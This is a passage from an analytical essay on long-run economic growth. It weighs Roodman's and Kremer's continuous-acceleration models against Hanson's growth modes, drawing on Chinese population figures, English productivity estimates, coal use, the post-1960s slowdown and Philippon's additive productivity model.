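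Deng thinks historians have been too quick to reject the official population figures. Villagers took turns registering taxpayers, and for long periods officials could compare a tax list of people or households with a separate list of landowners. This shows that the state could count people, but it may not have counted everyone, since people had a reason to stay off a tax register. Deng admits that some of the figures do not add up, especially those from about 1650 to 1750. For the years after 1350, modern estimates differ from the official record by as much as 200 million people.

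Christiano thought the Chinese population series was the only dataset in Garfinkel's review that could count as evidence on its own. After averaging it over longer periods and allowing for noise, he thought it was compatible with continuous acceleration. He expected Roodman's model to fit it better than a sequence of exponentials, but he did not report a test. The result of such a test would depend on which population series was used, because smoothing removes the fluctuations that a model of random shocks is supposed to explain.

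The smoothed figures still include large swings. Garfinkel notes that McEvedy and Jones have China's population doubling between 1000 and 1200, under the Song dynasty. That is 0.35% a year, more than four times Hanson's farming rate. He thinks, from his reading of Chinese economic history, that much of the country's growth between 200 and 1800 came from new crops, reclaimed land and larger markets, and less from better tools and methods. One of the most important new crops was an early-ripening rice from Champa, in present-day Vietnam. If China was typical of farming societies, the flow of new inventions in Kremer's model accounts for only part of their growth.

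### The dispute over 10,000 BC to AD 1500

Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, gives the boldest continuous reading of the period. He argues that population growth never passed from stagnation to expansion, because there was no stagnation. Kremer's figures are less tidy when divided into intervals:

| Period | Population at start and end (millions) | Average growth per year |
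|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 to 5 | 0.004% |
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 to 50 | 0.058% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.044% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.095% |

Growth is much slower in the first interval than in any other, but shows no clear trend after that. With a scale exponent of 0.55, growth in the last interval should be nearly six times as fast as between 5000 and 1000 BC, but in these figures it is only 1.6 times as fast.

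Garfinkel's regressions give the same impression. When he started in 10,000 BC and added one data point at a time, acceleration was not significant until about 1750. When he gave longer intervals more weight, it became significant for most of the period. But that result depended mostly on the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BC. Without that interval, acceleration was again not significant until roughly the industrial revolution.

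In the continuous model, growth in the first interval was slow because the population was small. In the mode model, it was slow because most people were still foraging, so the interval belongs to the earlier mode or to the transition. The growth estimate for this interval is among the least reliable, and it conflicts with the radiocarbon evidence. At 0.04% a year, population would have grown more than sevenfold in those 5,000 years instead of by a quarter.

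Christiano thought a regression on yearly growth rates was the wrong test, because it adds assumptions and is sensitive to noise. He preferred to compare growth over spans as long as possible. Suppose the economy grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years. It would then have grown by a factor of

5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000

before AD 1. With 170 million people in AD 1, there would have been only about 13,000 in 10,000 BC. The standard guess is four million, and nobody thinks it is that far off. On this reasoning, growth must have accelerated between the two periods.

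The calculation is extremely sensitive to its inputs, as Christiano recognised. Fivefold growth by 1700 is high if it refers to population, which in De Long's figures did not grow that much until the late eighteenth century. The end date also matters, because faster modern growth had already begun by 1700. Christiano said that a test of farming alone should stop at about 1500. If growth from AD 1 to 1500 was only twofold, perhaps because the figure for AD 1 is wrong by 50%, the same method implies about a hundredfold growth before AD 1. The next table applies the method to several cases, with 425 million people in 1500.

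| Population in AD 1 | Growth after AD 1 | Implied growth from 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Implied population in 10,000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 5-fold by 1700 | 13,000-fold | 13,000 |
| 170 million | 2.5-fold by 1500 | 450-fold | 380,000 |
| 212 million | 2-fold by 1500 | 100-fold | 2.1 million |
| 255 million | 1.7-fold by 1500 | 30-fold | 8.5 million |

The last two rows are compatible with a population of about four million in 10,000 BC, given how uncertain that figure is. The growth rate from 10,000 BC to 1500 would be constant if there were about 230 million people in AD 1, which is 36% more than the standard figure but well within HYDE's margin of error. That rate would be 0.04% a year, the same as the radiocarbon estimate. The match is suggestive, but it depends on the guesses for population in 10,000 BC and 1500.

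Without a reliable figure for AD 1, Christiano concluded, the choice between the models depends on other evidence and on how plausible each model seemed beforehand. He thinks these still favor continuous acceleration, partly because of how he weights different periods. If growth tends to speed up after a certain number of doublings, the number of doublings in a period matters more than its length in years. World product doubled about seven times between 10,000 BC and 1500, and about as often between 1500 and 2000. Christiano therefore treats the changes within the farming period as perhaps a sixth of the total evidence. Someone who thinks a speed-up is equally likely in any year would give those eleven millennia far more weight.

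Both models can fit what is known of the farming period, which is consistent with either a constant average growth rate or mild acceleration. The evidence fits worst with the strict version of Kremer's model, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to population. It also gives little support to the idea that farming alone caused a jump in growth, because the fastest-growing foragers may already have grown as fast as the early farmers.

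### Brain size as an earlier mode

The growth of animal brains gives Hanson a third speed-up to go with the two economic ones. Its doubling time of 34 million years combines the trends in body mass and in relative brain size, which is brain volume divided by body volume to the power of 2/3. With doubling times of 70 and 50 million years for the two, maximum brain size doubled at a rate of

(2/3)/70 + 1/50 ≈ 1/34

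times per million years.

The trend in brain size is much weaker evidence than the farming transition because brain size is not output. Farmed food could overtake foraged food because the two can be added together, but a brain volume cannot be added to a number of people, so there is no date at which foraging became the larger of the two. The trend also follows whichever animal had the largest brain at the time, and does not measure how much animals produced or how many of them there were.

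Foraging may well have required a large enough brain, and it also required hands, but these requirements do not explain why the ratio of foraging's growth rate to that of brains should resemble the ratio of farming's growth rate to foraging's.

The choice of measure also affects the inputs to Hanson's forecast. Maximum brain size gives about 16 doublings over 550 million years and makes foraging 152 times faster than the mode before it. Relative brain size would give 11 doublings and a factor of 223, and body mass would give about 8 doublings and a factor of 312. Under the rule that starts counting in 2020, using body mass would move the latest of his sample dates from 2120 to about 2070.

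## The industrial revolution: a jump, or the end of a long acceleration

The change from farming to industry is much better documented than the coming of farming, because England has wage records, manorial accounts and land rents. But world totals are rough until the nineteenth century, and they give a different impression from the English records of how suddenly growth sped up.

### World growth by period

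The rates below follow from the totals that Roodman assembled, mostly from Maddison's work. They compound continuously.

| Period | World product | Population | Income per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1600 | 0.24% | 0.24% | 0.01% |
| 1600–1700 | 0.13% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52% | 0.46% | 0.07% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84% | 0.41% | 0.43% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.79% | 1.3% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 0.93% | 0.84% |
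| 1950–1973 | 4.8% | 1.9% | 2.9% |

World economic growth rose about twentyfold over four centuries, but never more than about fourfold from one period to the next, so the first column alone doesn't clearly show when the industrial revolution happened. Income per head changed more abruptly. It rose only 14% in the 320 years before 1820, then grew six times as fast between 1820 and 1870, and three times as fast as that after 1870. Nearly all the economic growth before 1820 came from population growth.

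The first column may also make growth look smoother than it was, because its dates are so far apart. The totals for 1700, 1820 and 1870 would be almost the same if world growth had stayed at 0.13% until 1750, then jumped to 0.8% and remained there until 1870.

Even if the acceleration was gradual, it was steeper than Roodman's equation allows. Between the sixteenth century and the period from 1870 to 1913, average output rose 5.7-fold and the growth rate 8.5-fold. These increases imply a scale exponent of about 1.2, more than twice his estimate of 0.55.

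### When English productivity began to grow

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) gives the most careful recent estimates of productivity for a single country, covering England from 1250 to 1870. Productivity here means how much output people get from given amounts of land, labour and capital. The version published in 2025 has the same main results.

Their method uses the Malthusian link between population and wages. With a fixed amount of land, more workers means lower wages, so in logarithms

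w = φ + a − α·l

where w is the real wage, l is labour, a is productivity and φ is a constant. The slope α says how strongly wages fall as the workforce grows. If α is known, any wage higher than the workforce would predict must come from higher productivity.

Bouscasse and colleagues used the Black Death to estimate the slope because it killed so many people for reasons unrelated to wages. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s, when a new law capping wages at their pre-plague level may have kept them down. They found a slope of 0.70, which means halving the workforce raises wages by about 62%.

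For three centuries, wages and population in England moved in opposite directions along nearly the same curve. Population halved between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose a great deal. Population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. During the seventeenth century, however, wages and population began to rise together, which requires higher productivity.

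The estimated growth rates depend heavily on what the model includes:

| Version of the model | Before about 1600, per decade | About 1600 to 1800, per decade | After 1810, per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, and land's importance allowed to fall | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version. Allowing for changes in days worked raises its two later figures to 3% and 6%. In every version, productivity growth begins around 1600 and is faster in the nineteenth century, but the increase after 1810 ranges from twofold to more than fivefold.

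The model estimates the first date from the data, with a 60% probability that the change came before 1640 and 73% that it came before 1680, but the second date is an assumption. An early abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), also has growth accelerating around 1810, but another draft of *When Did Growth Begin?* puts the change around 1770.

The model also assumes that average growth is constant within each period, so its steps are not evidence that growth rose in steps. In the version with only land and labour, productivity grew by 3.2% a decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2% from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5% from 1680 to 1810. This suggests that growth accelerated mildly within the middle period, before a much larger acceleration after 1810.

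The estimate of zero before 1600 also does not rule out slow growth. Kremer's population figures for 1200 to 1500 imply productivity growth of 0.4% a decade, which is well within the margin of error. Historians' estimates for the whole period also differ. Broadberry and colleagues found slow but steady growth in British income per head from 1270, while in Gregory Clark's series productivity is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity almost doubled between 1500 and 1850.

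If their preferred estimates are right, England was in neither of Hanson's two modes between 1600 and 1800. Productivity growth of 2% a decade would let population grow by nearly 0.4% a year without lowering wages. That is about five times Hanson's farming rate, but much slower than growth in the nineteenth century. The period lasted two centuries, so it fits poorly as either a brief transition or a long-lasting mode.

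### Coal and the shortage of land

Most of the energy in a farming economy came from the land. Draught animals needed fodder, workers needed food, and firewood needed forests. Coal removed this limit. Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce estimates by the historian E. A. Wrigley of energy use in England and Wales:

| Year | Coal (petajoules) | All other sources (petajoules) | Coal's share |
|---|---|---|---|
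| 1560 | 7 | 58 | 11% |
| 1700 | 84 | 85 | 50% |
| 1750 | 141 | 90 | 61% |
| 1800 | 409 | 108 | 79% |
| 1850 | 1,689 | 146 | 92% |

These figures resemble Hanson's simple sum of a small, fast-growing sector and a large, slow-growing one. Between 1560 and 1700, coal use grew by 1.8% a year and other energy use by 0.3%. Total energy use grew by 0.7% a year in that period and by 2.5% between 1800 and 1850, largely because coal had become most of the total. Coal's own growth was much steadier, averaging 1.9% a year from 1560 to 1850, although it slowed after 1700 and reached 2.8% after 1800. A sector that grows at a fairly constant rate for centuries can therefore make the total grow gradually faster.

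The effect on wages came through land. In the preferred version of the model, a 1% increase in land would have raised output by 0.54% before industrialisation but by only 0.29% in 1860. Bouscasse and colleagues infer this fall from land rents, which rose only modestly after 1760 while the workforce and the capital stock grew enormously. A 10% increase in the number of workers would have lowered wages by about 6.5% before industrialisation and by about 4% in 1860.

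Their preferred version has such a small increase in productivity growth after 1810 because it attributes much of the faster output growth to the shrinking importance of land rather than to productivity. Output growth increases just as much either way, so the lower productivity figure doesn't show that the industrial revolution was gradual.

The declining importance of land may help explain why the growth that began around 1600 continued. In a Malthusian economy, steady productivity growth raises wages until population grows fast enough to stop them rising further. Productivity growth of 6% a decade would eventually raise wages fourfold if land were as important as it was before industry, but 19-fold if land were only as important as it was in 1860. Several earlier societies, including Song China and the Dutch Republic, had long periods of prosperity that later faded. England's might have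 faded too if its economy had continued to depend as heavily on land.

### Reasons to expect a jump

Garfinkel's case that industry is a different kind of economy goes well beyond fossil fuels. He lists seven features of farming societies:

- Most production was agricultural.
- Plants and animals supplied the energy.
- Goods and news travelled no faster than wind or animals could carry them.
- Nearly everyone was poor, uneducated and largely unfree.
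- Many modern financial, legal and political institutions did not exist.
- Hostility to commerce was common, and few people believed in progress.
- Organised research played almost no part in growth.

He also points to the huge differences in growth between modern countries, which population size does not explain. Bad institutions can hold a country back for decades, and growth can surge once they change. Farming societies may have had many such obstacles at once.

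The economic historian Robert Allen explains how one change could have led to others. Expanding trade created a boom in England, especially in textiles, and wages became unusually high. England also had large, accessible coal reserves, and people were already burning coal in place of wood. High wages and cheap energy made it profitable to invent machines that replaced workers, such as the spinning jenny, and machines that burned coal, such as the steam engine. For example, a machine that costs £100 a year to run and replaces ten workers loses money if each worker earns £8 a year but saves money if each earns £12, so inventors in a low-wage country would have had little reason to develop it. Jobs in trade and manufacturing also encouraged people to learn to read and calculate, which later helped organised research develop. Growth that had depended on trade then came to depend on innovation,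 and the new methods spread to other countries.

Economists have built formal models in which a gradual change produces a switch of this kind. Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott's *Malthus to Solow* (2002) is one of the simplest. It works as follows:

1. People can produce the same goods in two ways. The old way uses land, labour and capital, while the new way needs only labour and capital.
2. Knowledge of each method improves at its own constant rate. At first the new method is so inefficient that nobody uses it.
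3. Population growth keeps wages roughly constant under the old method. The cost of producing with the new method therefore falls steadily as knowledge of it improves.
4. Eventually the new method becomes cheap enough to compete, and labour and capital begin to move to it.
5. Land matters less and less, so population growth no longer cancels out rising wages. Income per head starts to grow.

If the new method would have cost twice as much as the old one in 1600, and its cost fell by 0.35% a year, it would become competitive around 1800, after two centuries with no visible change. The declining importance of land in England fits this model well, although the decline took a century or more. As in Hanson's equations, the new method oddly improves for centuries before anyone uses it. The model also assumes the growth rates it is supposed to explain, so it gives no reason to expect a third method.

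Oded Galor and David Weil's *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000) models the switch as a result of growth itself. A larger population produces faster technological progress, as in Kremer's model. Faster progress makes education more valuable, so parents eventually choose to have fewer children and educate them better. Education speeds up technological progress further, while lower birth rates keep population growth from absorbing the gains. Roodman thinks richer models of this kind can better explain both the industrial revolution and the slow, steady growth of recent decades, the two things his own equation handles worst. In Galor and Weil's model, a continuous increase in population leads to a distinct new regime, so the distinction between a jump and a continuous process is not always clear.

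### Reasons to expect a gradual change

Christiano's main objection to the list of differences was that causes changing at different times would produce a smooth curve. The dates in England support him. Movable-type printing spread across Europe after 1450, and literacy rose in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. The East India Company was founded in 1600. The political settlement that many economists credit with securing property rights came in 1688, and steam power became important much later. These changes span more than three centuries, which may be short compared with the farming era but is long compared with the few years Hanson expects the next transition to take.

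Much of the acceleration also happened too early for coal to explain it. World growth in the eighteenth century was already several times faster than in the Middle Ages, and coal mattered little outside England until the nineteenth. Garfinkel agrees that fossil fuels did not cause this earlier rise, and thinks the rise helped bring the English economy to the point where coal could transform it. Christiano replied that if earlier conditions had already caused a great acceleration, he would want to understand and forecast those conditions.

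Garfinkel answered that the earlier rise may have had an unusual cause, the arrival of American crops in the Old World, which could happen only once. A new crop raises the number of people the land can support, but growth should slow again as the population approaches the new limit.

The population figures neither confirm nor rule this out. World population grew by 0.46% a year between 1700 and 1820 and by 0.41% over the next fifty years. A slight slowdown would be expected if the effect of the crops was fading, but industry was also supporting more people by then. Garfinkel also admitted that the exchange could count as a result of technological progress, since it depended on ships that could cross the Atlantic. In that case, it belongs in the continuous model as one of many improvements.

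### Sharp changes at different dates

Ege Erdil, a forecaster who favors distinct growth phases, has another explanation for the smooth world curve. Industry began in Britain and the Netherlands, then spread to the rest of Europe and countries Europeans had settled, and later to Japan and others. Even if each country changed abruptly, the world total would accelerate gradually. He thinks this is why Hanson's preferred fit puts the industrial crossover as late as 2020.

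World growth can look as if it accelerated gradually even if each region's growth jumped suddenly, as long as the jumps came at different times. Suppose four equally large regions each grow by 0.1% a year until they switch overnight to 2%, one in 1800 and the others in 1850, 1900 and 1950. World growth then averages 0.8% a year from 1800 to 1850, 1.5% from 1850 to 1900 and 1.9% from 1900 to 1950.

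France seems to be an example of such a national jump. In Roodman's data, French income per head was almost the same in 1820 as in 1400, then grew by 1.0% a year until 1870 and by 1.4% a year until 1913. But France could adopt methods that others had already developed. A sudden change in a country that is catching up does not show that the leading economy changed suddenly, and any forecast of a new mode depends on the leading economy.

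Britain led the industrial revolution, and its growth accelerated slowly. In an exchange with Erdil, a commenter cited a long series in which British output grew by 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and by 2% a year from then until the early twentieth century. Growth was about 1% around 1781 and passed 3% only later in the twentieth century. The commenter had not checked how reliable the figures were. Even 0.6% is very fast for a farming society, since output doubles in little more than a century at that rate. It is hard to tell from these figures whether the industrial transition had begun by 1476.

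Bouscasse and colleagues partly answer this. Until about 1600, the English population was recovering from the plagues, and wages fell as it grew. Output rose because there were more workers, not because they were more productive, so the early growth in the series need not be the start of industry. However, the commenter had noted that growth well before 1781 still looks fast when measured from one population peak to the next. Recovery from the plagues also cannot explain why growth kept accelerating for so long after 1781.

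Erdil had thought that the British transition began in the first half of the seventeenth century and ended around the time of the Napoleonic Wars, close to the two breaks in the English productivity estimates. But part of his evidence was a sudden rise in income per head in the mid-seventeenth century, and he came to think that the English Civil War might have distorted those figures. He accepted that the British figures are evidence for a smoother change rather than a sharp one, and that the picture was less clear than he had believed.

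Differences in timing therefore explain part of the gradual acceleration in the world total, but not why Britain's own acceleration took so long. They also do not justify Hanson's industrial growth rate of 11% a year, which is several times faster than any rate Britain has sustained.

### How unusual the record is under the continuous model

In the comments on Garfinkel's review, Roodman reported fitting his equation to data from 10,000 BC to 1700 and comparing its prediction for 1820 with actual output. The p-value was about 0.1, meaning that if the equation were right, output that far above the prediction would occur about one time in ten.

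That is weak evidence of a jump. Researchers usually reject a model only when the p-value is below 0.05, and even that threshold is lenient for a date chosen because historians already thought something unusual happened then. The figure for 1820 is also based on rough estimates for most of the world. Roodman's conclusion that the jumps were more than noise needs more support than this one result.

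The similarly high figures for 1870 and 1913 provide some evidence against the equation. The series has 35 figures, so a few should be that high by chance. But if the equation were right, the chance of three in a row anywhere in the series would be about 3%.

The constants Roodman fitted to the whole record show which of the three is the largest surprise. The forecasts in this table are rough medians, in billions of 1990 dollars, and each starts from actual output at the beginning of the period.

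| Period | Forecast for the end of the period | Actual output | Actual above forecast by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 640 | 741 | 15% |
| 1820–1870 | 970 | 1,128 | 16% |
| 1870–1913 | 1,510 | 2,767 | 83% |

The first two differences are well within the range of the equation's random shocks, but the third is not. Output in 1913 was higher than in about 98% of the histories the equation would produce starting from 1870. The strongest evidence against smooth acceleration therefore comes from the late nineteenth century, when industry was spreading to many countries, rather than from the decades usually called the industrial revolution. The data for the later period are also much better.

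A defender of the continuous model could say that shocks last longer than Roodman assumed. The commenter who debated Erdil suggested that good institutions, or a run of easy technical advances, could keep growth high for a long time. This would explain the three high figures without a change of mode. But a favorable shock lasting a century would look almost the same as a jump in the growth rate.

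## The present mode: slower growth since the 1960s and a shrinking population ahead

The fast growth that began around 1870 peaked in the 1960s, and world growth has been lower in every decade since. The continuous model does not explain this well. A plateau is compatible with the mode model, but a long decline would mean that the industrial economy's growth might run out before anything faster replaces it.

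### World growth by decade

| Decade | Average growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 5.1% | 14 years |
| 1960s | 5.5% | 13 years |
| 1970s | 4.1% | 17 years |
| 1980s and 1990s | about 3% | about 23 years |
| 2000s | 3.4% | 21 years |
| 2010s | 3.0% | 23 years |
| 2020s, up to 2027 | 2.5% | 28 years |

The last row is a forecast from the World Bank's *GEP June 2025 Foreword* (2025) that would make the 2020s the slowest decade for growth since the 1960s. The outlook has changed little since. In January the World Bank (2026) forecast growth of 2.6% for 2026, and Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a ‘lost decade’* that it had cut this to 2.5% by June.

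Some of the recent weakness comes from temporary shocks. Lichtenberg lists the pandemic, the invasion of Ukraine, a surge in inflation and interest rates, and a new war in the Middle East. Other causes are slower-moving. According to Fortune (2023), the World Bank warned that growth could fall to 2.2% a year until 2030, partly because the world's workforce is ageing and private investment is declining. The bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, thinks growth in the 2030s could exceed the average of the 2000s if governments manage artificial intelligence, clean energy and regional trade well. Growth would still be well below its 1960s rate.

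The International Monetary Fund's figures also show a slowdown, though they are higher because the IMF gives more weight to poorer countries, which tend to grow faster. In April the IMF (2026) expected growth to settle at about 3.2% a year in the medium term, compared with an average of 3.7% for 2000 to 2019, according to NCB Capital Markets' *IMF Cuts the Outlook for Global Growth* (2026). Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026) reports that in October the IMF still called medium-term prospects "lackluster".

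Most of the fall in these figures came between the 1960s and the 1980s. NIESR's *Will the 2010s be viewed as a period of global growth* finds that growth in most of the 2010s was close to its pace in the 1980s and 1990s, after a faster period in the 2000s. Macrobond's *The sluggish 2020s extend a multi-decade plateau in global growth* (2024) puts growth in the 1990s only slightly above growth in the 2020s. A drop followed by a plateau describes the data since 1960 at least as well as a downward-sloping straight line.

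Between the 1960s and the 2010s, world economic growth fell by 2.5 percentage points. Population growth fell by about one point over the same period, so roughly 1.5 points of the decline came from slower growth in income per person.

Growth in income per person has been steadier in the United States, which has been at or near the technological frontier since the Second World War. The IMF expects American output to grow by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, according to Khaleej Times. If population grows by 0.7% a year, as it did in the 2010s, output per person would grow by 1.6%, close to the average of 1.7% since 1820. But Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, reports that a measure of productivity adjusted for workers' education grew by around 2% a year in the early 1950s and only 0.5% after 2010.

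### Vinding's argument from doublings

In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding notes that long-range economic forecasts generally show growth continuing to decline. He also treats the worsening fit of Roodman's equation since 1980 as evidence against the equation.

The world economy has doubled roughly three times since 1960, yet it grows more slowly now than it did then. Vinding finds that in De Long's series, three doublings from any earlier starting point brought a clear increase in the underlying growth rate. For example, output doubled about three times between 600 BC and 1715, and growth was much faster at the end of that period than at the start.

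Counting in doublings, as Christiano did for the farming era, makes the slowdown look more important. The past sixty years are a tiny part of economic history, but they contain three doublings, about a fifth of all those since 10,000 BC.

Someone who expects faster growth can reply that growth has slowed before and then accelerated. World population growth slowed by more than half after AD 1 but later recovered. World economic growth nearly halved in the seventeenth century, then quadrupled after 1700. It slipped again between 1913 and 1950, just before the fastest growth on record.

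However, output didn't double during any of these lulls. Even in the thousand years after AD 1, it grew by only 0.9 doublings. These examples show that slow periods can end, but none was as long as the present one by Vinding's measure.

His argument also rests on few cases, since there were only about twelve doublings between 10,000 BC and 1960, enough for four separate stretches of three. The early doublings depend on guesses about population, and the later ones include the industrial revolution. Four cases from one unusually successful history are weak evidence that growth always rises after three doublings, or that its failure to rise now means a permanent change.

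Vinding considers the argument only weak evidence that growth will keep slowing. He mainly uses it against the claim that the historical record points to a faster growth mode. It succeeds at that because growth accelerated for a long time and then slowed substantially, so anyone who forecasts faster growth has to explain why the earlier trend should return.

### Whether farming slowed down as well

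In the S-curve version of the mode model, growth slows within each mode until a breakthrough revives it. Slow growth would then be normal late in a mode and would not be evidence against a faster mode following.

The farming record gives this idea some support. Population grew by 0.12% a year from 1000 BC to AD 1 but by only 0.08% a year in the seventeenth century. By then it was about six times its size in the middle of the earlier period, so it had doubled more than two and a half times. This slowdown is close to the precedent that Vinding could not find, and a large acceleration followed it.

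The comparison is weak, though, because it sets one century against an average over ten, and growth varies more in single centuries. The rate for the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries together was 0.16%, higher than the 0.12% for the millennium before AD 1. The earlier rate also depends on an unreliable population total for AD 1. If the true total was a quarter lower, the rate was 0.09%.

Evidence from individual regions fits the S-curve better. Many surges that archaeologists have found ended in stagnation, and China's population doubled under the Song dynasty but did not keep growing at that rate. But plagues and wars can also end growth, so these cases do not show that farming had exhausted its possibilities. World growth late in the farming era looks uneven, with no clear final slowdown.

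### Fewer births

In Kremer's model, rising output increases the number of inventors. The demographic transition weakened this link. The transition affects growth in two ways, at different speeds.

The simpler effect of falling births is on the number of workers. Output is the number of workers multiplied by output per worker, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. When workforce growth falls from 2% a year to 1%, economic growth falls by one percentage point if productivity growth does not change. This effect begins about twenty years after births fall, because children take that long to join the workforce.

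The effect on ideas takes longer to appear. In Charles Jones's version of Kremer's model, technology can keep growing at a steady rate only if the number of researchers also grows. A smaller generation affects that number only once its members are old enough to do research. Until then, countries can also train a larger share of their people as researchers.

World population growth peaked in 1968, but the largest fall in economic growth came over the following decade or so, when the children of the 1960s were still at school. Slower population growth therefore cannot have caused most of that drop. The oil shocks of the 1970s and the end of rapid catch-up growth in countries such as Japan contributed to it. The demographic transition better explains why growth has not recovered since, and its full effect has probably not arrived yet.

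### More researchers for the same growth

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, gives another explanation. It defines research productivity as a technology's percentage growth rate divided by the number of people working on it. If growth stays constant while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must be falling.

Their best-known example is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles roughly every two years. As Philippon summarises the result, keeping up that pace may take 18 times as many resources as in the 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 18.

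This decline is fairly mild when spread over the number of doublings. If it took place over 45 years, there were about 22 doublings, and each needed around 14% more research than the one before. In Jones's equation, φ, which measures how much existing technology helps with new discoveries, would be about 0.8. Improving a chip by a given percentage gets harder as chips improve, but the difficulty rises much more slowly than the chips improve.

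Alexey Guzey and colleagues objected that the finding depends on measuring progress in percentages. In the same example, productivity measured as transistors added per researcher rose by a factor of several hundred thousand. Both calculations are correct, but forecasting the growth rate requires the percentage measure. The objection applies more to the word "harder", since researchers may be achieving more each year even while the growth rate falls.

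Vinding suggests that physical limits are part of the reason for slower progress. Electric motors and pumps are already about 90% efficient, so engineers cannot double their efficiency again. Other technologies, such as heat pumps, can still improve a lot. When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, current heat pumps deliver about four units of heat for each unit of electricity, while a perfect one would deliver about 30. Limits on particular machines therefore do not mean that the whole economy is near a limit, although they do prevent engineers from repeating some of the improvements that produced past growth.

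### Productivity that grows by constant amounts

Philippon argues that productivity was never growing exponentially, so a falling growth rate is what economists should have expected. In his additive model, productivity A rises by a fixed amount b each year:

A(t) = A₀ + b·t

The growth rate is the yearly increase divided by the level:

growth rate = b / (A₀ + b·t)

Because productivity rises by the same amount each year from an ever higher level, its growth rate falls toward zero. For the United States after the Second World War, Philippon sets productivity in 1947 at 1 and finds that it rose by about 0.0245 every year. The next table extends that linear trend. Its last column assumes that businesses add capital in step with productivity, which makes output per hour grow 1/0.7 times as fast as productivity.

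| Year | Productivity (1947 = 1) | Productivity growth | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.00 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 1967 | 1.49 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 1987 | 1.98 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 2007 | 2.47 | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 2027 | 2.96 | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 2067 | 3.94 | 0.6% | 0.9% |

At a constant growth rate of 2.45%, productivity would reach 6.9 by 2027, compared with 2.96 under additive growth. Because capital accumulates too, additive growth would still make the yearly gain in output per hour about 60% larger in 2027 than in 1947, though output per hour would be growing only a third as fast in percentage terms.

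To test the model, Philippon imagined two forecasters in 1983 with data since 1947. One assumes that productivity grows by a constant percentage each year (the exponential model), and the other that it grows by a constant amount (the additive model). Both models fit the years up to 1983 about equally well, but only the additive model gives a good forecast of productivity from 1984 to 2019. He then repeated the exercise with 10-year forecasts for 23 countries from 1890 onwards. The exponential model's errors were 30% to 60% larger on average, and the additive model did better in every country.

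In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) ran a more formal test on American data up to 2022. They compared an additive model, in which growth adds an amount each year, with an exponential model, in which it adds a percentage, and let the amount or percentage change over time. They scored each model by the probability its 10-year forecasts had given to what happened. They started with a 90% weight on the exponential model. The data up to 1960 barely changed this, because a jump in productivity around 1930 made the models hard to tell apart. From the 1970s the weight shifted to the additive model, which had close to 100% by 2022.

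The newer paper makes weaker claims about other countries. The evidence favors the additive model in most of the 23 instead of all of them, with Ireland the main exception, and is ambiguous for China. The near-certainty for the United States also applies only to a choice between two models, and Jones and colleagues say they could not reject some models in which the yearly gains rise slightly over time.

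The result also depends on how one measures productivity. In Philippon's data, yearly American increments are constant when productivity includes the effects of better education, but they seem to shrink slightly when he removes only those effects. Education levels cannot keep rising as they did in the twentieth century, and employers can end the exclusion of talented women and black men from skilled jobs only once. He acknowledges that future increments could therefore be smaller.

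Additive growth does not explain the whole slowdown either. Measured in units of American productivity in 1947, the yearly increment fell from 0.037 before 1990 to 0.016 afterwards in the euro area, and from 0.029 to 0.012 in Japan. Productivity growth in both therefore slowed even by the additive standard, and by more than Philippon would expect from the end of catch-up growth.

The model also does not explain why the increments have not grown with research effort. Jones and colleagues think their results imply a φ close to zero for the whole economy, which means each discovery adds a fixed amount. But if φ is zero, four times as many researchers should produce increments four times as large. American research effort has risen greatly since the war, and the increments have not. Either extra researchers add much less than the first ones did, or something else determines the pace of growth.

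### Jumps in the yearly amount

Productivity cannot always have grown by the same increment. If American productivity had always risen by the amount it did in the 1890s, it would have been zero in 1831. Philippon therefore looked for dates when the increment changed and found three, around 1650 and 1830 in Britain and around 1930 in the United States. He linked these changes to major technologies such as electricity.

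| Period | Yearly increment (1890 = 1 in each country) | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1650–1830 | 0.0014 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| Britain, 1830–1914 | 0.0058 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| United States, 1890–1933 | 0.017 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| United States, 1933–2019 | 0.057 | 3.3% | 0.7–0.9% |

The last cell is a range because Philippon's increments add up to a productivity level of about 6.7 in 2019, but he puts the level at around 8. The British figures are rough because he had to infer productivity from income per person without knowing hours worked.

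In this table, the growth rate jumps when the increment rises, then declines until the next jump. Productivity growth averages about 0.3% a year in Britain before 1830, 0.6% there until 1914, and at least 1.5% in the United States after 1933. Taken alone, these averages look like a sequence of growth modes, even though growth is never steady within any period.

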